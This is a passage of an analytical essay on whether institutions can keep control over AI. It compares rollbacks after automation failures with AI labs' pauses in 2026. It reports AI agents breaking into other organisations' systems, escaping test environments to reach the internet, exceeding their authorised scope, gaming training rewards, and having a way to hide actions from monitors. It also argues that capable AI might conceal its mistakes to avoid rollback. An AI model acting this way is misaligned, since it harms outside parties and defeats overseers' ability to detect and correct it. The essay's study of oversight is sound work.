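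Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the calculator's harmless record might not apply to AI, a question Russell left open. A calculator took over arithmetic but still needed someone who knew what to calculate. Earlier machines either made people more productive or replaced them at narrow tasks, so people remained necessary, but AI might replace them at nearly all mental work. This difference has nothing to do with goals, so the record of past technologies could fail to apply to AI even if the goallessness objection were wrong. The record could also fail to apply without a loss of control in the usual sense, because each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

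The argument is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios make a strong assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If AI stayed worse than people at some essential work, people would keep the influence that comes from doing it. States that live on oil revenue partly test the claim about taxes, with mixed results. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers, at least if they exist beforehand, though Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work.

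### Whether somebody still has to answer for the work

Narayanan expects firms to keep needing people because somebody has to be accountable. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, published in the magazine Persuasion, he divided mental work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. Each takes up very roughly a third of a software engineer's job. AI now writes most code, he said, but the number of employed engineers is still growing because the work of deciding and delivering has expanded. Delivery includes checking the code, fitting it into the customer's systems, and answering for it if it fails.

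The demand for someone who can be held responsible comes largely from outside the firm. A client who loses money through bad advice wants somebody to sue, and the law often requires a named person, such as the auditor who signs a company's accounts. A firm that would happily do without such people may have to keep them to sell anything.

Mounk replied that this may describe only today's organisations, which want somebody to fire or blame after a disaster and find it hard to reform themselves. A corporation built around AI from the start could have a completely different structure and use AI to make many of the judgements people now make.

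His objection is strong when applied to clients. Many people already buy from companies without knowing any employee's name, and a refund or an insurance policy often satisfies them better than a manager's apology. If an AI-run firm charged half as much and insured its work, many clients would probably accept it. The objection is weaker when applied to the law, since a new kind of firm must obey existing rules until someone changes them. A Delaware company, for example, needs human directors however it organises its work. But firms can lobby to change such rules, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to.

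Accountability also doesn't guarantee control. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive could still go to prison for a decision, which is a good reason to check it. But someone who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that owners can't be deterred from allowing a harm they had no practical way to prevent. An accountable person can withhold power from an AI system only if they have the time and knowledge to refuse and their firm can survive the refusal.

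Gatekeeping therefore looks less reliable in markets than in hospitals or licensing offices. In the calculation with invented numbers, the argument for gatekeeping had an even chance of being sound, and the total risk was about 5.8%. If markets reduce that chance to one in three, the estimate that doesn't depend on the record of past technologies rises from 12.5% to 15%, and the total becomes

0.58 × 1% + 0.42 × 15% ≈ 6.9%

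This figure covers only AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The risk that people willingly hand over control to systems that do as their owners ask would add to it.

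## What happens to autonomy after automated systems fail

If institutions control how far automated systems act alone, they should reduce that autonomy when a system fails. An autonomy rollback may mean switching the system off, narrowing what it can do, or making a person approve its decisions again. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on such rollbacks, because people have little control over a system if they never withdraw its autonomy.

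Several well-known failures can be compared by what failed, how long the system kept its autonomy after the first harm, who forced the change, and whether the system later regained its autonomy. None of the older systems tried to keep its autonomy, so these cases show how well institutions respond when the machine doesn't resist.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because the one sensor it relied on was wrong by about 20 degrees. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

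Within ten days of the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if the tail controls moved by themselves, but they did not change MCAS. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

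China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, waited until 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after it had been grounded for 20 months, with a redesigned MCAS that had less autonomy than before. The new version compares two sensors, normally acts only once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

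### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 an American fund company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to American regulators, high-speed trading programs passed many of the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9% for the day.

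About 13 minutes after the selling began, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price started to recover. Most individual shares had no such protection, and some sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Five weeks later, regulators approved automatic pauses in trading of the largest companies' shares. Under the rule that replaced these pauses in 2013, the price of a large company's shares normally has to stay within 5% of its recent average. If it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. But when trading paused nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015, some traders complained that the pauses made it harder to tell what exchange-traded funds were worth.

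Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had to switch off its own program. On 1 August 2012, it used new software that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new software started a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and that program kept sending orders after they had been filled. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

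Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program there too. Investors rescued the firm within a week, and it went on trading by computer.

A rule from 2010 already required firms like Knight to put automatic limits on their orders, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. In 2014 the commission adopted stricter rules for testing exchanges' computer systems, but these didn't cover firms like Knight.

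### Cruise's robotaxis

In August 2023 a California regulator let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. Its software then classified the collision incorrectly and made the car pull over, which was meant to be the safe response but dragged her about six metres.

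California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the dragging. It accused Cruise of showing officials only the part of the video before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging.

Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In 2024 it returned to the roads in a few cities with safety drivers, but it never carried the public without them again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The DMV's suspension applied only to Cruise, and Waymo continued to run driverless cars in San Francisco throughout.

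### Robodebt

From 2016 the Australian government used software to find people who might have received too much welfare. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job. Averaging gives them A$500 every fortnight, so they seem to have hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits. The government sent debt notices based on these averages and expected people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

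Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. People complained publicly within months of the launch, and tribunals cancelled individual debts from 2017. The government didn't appeal those decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the government kept using averaging for other people.

The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme's launch and just before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded the money it had collected, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government has not brought back averaging in that form.

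### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually required the person running the branch to make up the difference. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, mostly after prosecutions by the Post Office.

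Post Office managers and the courts treated Horizon's figures as proof, although the software could not itself accuse anybody. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and branch managers had no access to the records that might have provided such evidence. Many were falsely told that nobody else was having problems.

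*Computer Weekly* reported on the complaints in 2009. Ten years later, 555 claimants settled with the Post Office, and a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous. Even though Horizon had been discredited, post offices still used a later version of it in 2025, because attempts to replace it had repeatedly run late.

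### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies have also restricted their own systems after agents being tested reached other organisations' computers in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company next stopped running its most capable models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It allowed each kind of work to resume once that work was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout.

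OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible, but the two limits add up to an hour, and Knight lost $460 million in less time.

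OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. It expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had cut off the models' internet access.

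Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden the agents from its monitors.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and promoted it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its "new frontier model for your hardest projects".

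### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic found its own three breaches, which went back to April, only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It then paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that it also briefly paused its own hacking tests and, for several weeks, stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model trains).

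By 31 August both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review or better monitoring. In its tests, Anthropic now uses a program that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to the Chicago exchange's five-second pause than to OpenAI's half-hour alerts.

Anthropic is less certain of what went wrong than Boeing's engineers were. It suspects that its models learned recklessness partly from flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks and ran it in simulations, where it broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers to get a better score. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This supports Anthropic's suspicion, but it doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause,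 so fixing the tasks may not fix the behaviour.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

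### The cases compared

The times below run from the first harm, or from the first failure if the harm is hard to date.

| Case | What failed | Time until rollback | Who forced it | Did the autonomy come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Flight software that relied on one faulty sensor | 135 days | Aviation regulators | Yes, after 20 months, with tighter limits |
| Flash Crash | A selling program and other programs' reactions to it | About 13 minutes | An automatic pause at the exchange | Yes, after five seconds |
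| Knight Capital | An old program that sent unwanted orders | About 45 minutes | Knight | Yes, within days |
| Cruise | A robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian | 22 days | California's DMV | Only with safety drivers |
| Robodebt | Debts calculated from averaged income | Over three years | People who went to court | No |
| Horizon | Accounting software that courts took as proof | About 20 years | Branch managers who went to court | The software stayed, but without its former authority |
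| OpenAI, July | Agents that attacked other companies | About nine days | OpenAI | Yes, in stages, with more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that reached the internet | Same day, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI | Yes, after 11 days, without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that exceeded its instructions in tests | Before release | OpenAI | A successor came out about seven weeks later |
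| Anthropic | Models that breached three organisations | About three months | Anthropic | Mostly, by the end of August |

### What made some rollbacks quick

People act sooner on harm they can see. Everyone could see that two aircraft had crashed, and Knight could watch its losses grow by the minute. Robodebt and Horizon harmed thousands of people, each of whom seemed to have a private money problem.

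The cause of the harm also has to be clear. After one MAX crash, people could still blame the pilots or the airline's maintenance, but that was much harder after two similar crashes at different airlines. The Post Office blamed the people in its branches for two decades. OpenAI could not restrict the agents that had attacked Hugging Face until it knew they were its own.

Somebody must be able to switch the system off. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX with one order, but nobody could shut down every copy of an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and the Post Office could have stopped prosecuting. But the Australian government and the Post Office were both recovering money through their systems, and admitting a fault would have meant paying it back. The power to switch a system off therefore helps only if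 whoever holds it has a reason to use it, or if a regulator or court can make them.

The organisation also needs another way to do the work while the system is paused. Airlines could fly other aircraft, and Cruise's passengers could take a taxi. Post offices had no other accounting system, which is the main reason they still have Horizon. OpenAI's customers could keep using its existing models while training stopped. A firm that had replaced its accounts department with AI agents would find a pause much harder, particularly if its remaining staff had lost the skills to do the work themselves, which was Bainbridge's worry.

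The Flash Crash is a partial exception, because the exchange automatically paused trading based on price alone, before anybody knew the cause. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. For failures that unfold in minutes, such a rule is probably more useful than a quick investigation.

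### Failures that nobody noticed

A list of famous failures is a biased sample, because a failure that nobody notices can't lead to a rollback. The chance that a failure leads to one is

P(rollback) = P(noticed) × P(rollback | noticed)

If operators notice only 40% of failures and respond to 90% of those, they respond to just 36% of all failures. Their record would still look excellent if it counted only the failures they noticed.

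Anthropic's incidents show how easily this can happen. Anthropic did not roll anything back for about three months after the April breach because it usually checked only a sample of test records, and only after the tests. In September it wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that would have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors.

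Unlike MCAS, an AI system that models its controllers might hide its mistakes. It would have more reason to do so if it could work out that being caught leads to a rollback. People could then notice a smaller share of failures as systems become more capable, even if they responded perfectly to the ones they saw.

The bias also runs in the other direction, because quick, quiet rollbacks rarely get much attention. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Both became public months later, in the post about the summer's incidents. Companies may make many such corrections without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot count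 them.

### Whether the 2026 pauses show that institutions work

The 2026 pauses support Narayanan and Kapoor. Two leading companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work after failures, repaired some of what had gone wrong and resumed under tighter limits. They acted far faster than the Australian government or the Post Office. They also did not always wait for harm before acting. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, and Anthropic made its February and April changes before it knew of any breach.

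But the companies made their largest changes only after their agents had broken into other organisations. Calls for restraint from politicians and experts may have influenced them, but nobody forced them to stop, and no regulator set the conditions for ending a pause. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards.

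Voluntary restraint is also easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It had always been free to revise that pledge. It presents its latest measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but writes that at other times it doesn't, or is forced to act.

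Outsiders can't easily tell how much a voluntary pause costs. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. An index was adding the shares that day, which may have contributed to the rise, but investors don't seem to have expected a large loss.

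The MAX grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion by common estimates, and the company probably wouldn't have chosen to keep its best-selling aircraft on the ground for 20 months. The AI pauses look more like Knight switching off its own program. They are good evidence that companies will stop for days or weeks when a failure is embarrassing and their products stay on sale, but much weaker evidence about what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead, or if it profited from the failure as the Australian government did from Robodebt.

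In the calculation with invented numbers, the argument for gatekeeping had a one in three chance of being sound, and the total risk was about 6.9%. Suppose pauses like these had a probability of 0.9 if the argument is sound and perhaps 0.7 if it isn't, since companies might still have paused to protect their reputations. The chance that the argument is sound then rises to about 0.39, and the total risk falls to about 6.5%. Robodebt and Horizon don't raise the risk estimate again, because anyone making the original estimate should already have known about them.

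Amodei's position falls between the two readings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models. Diario TI reports that he thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Boeing needed the FAA's permission before the MAX could carry passengers again, but OpenAI needed no outside approval to restart training on 1 October.
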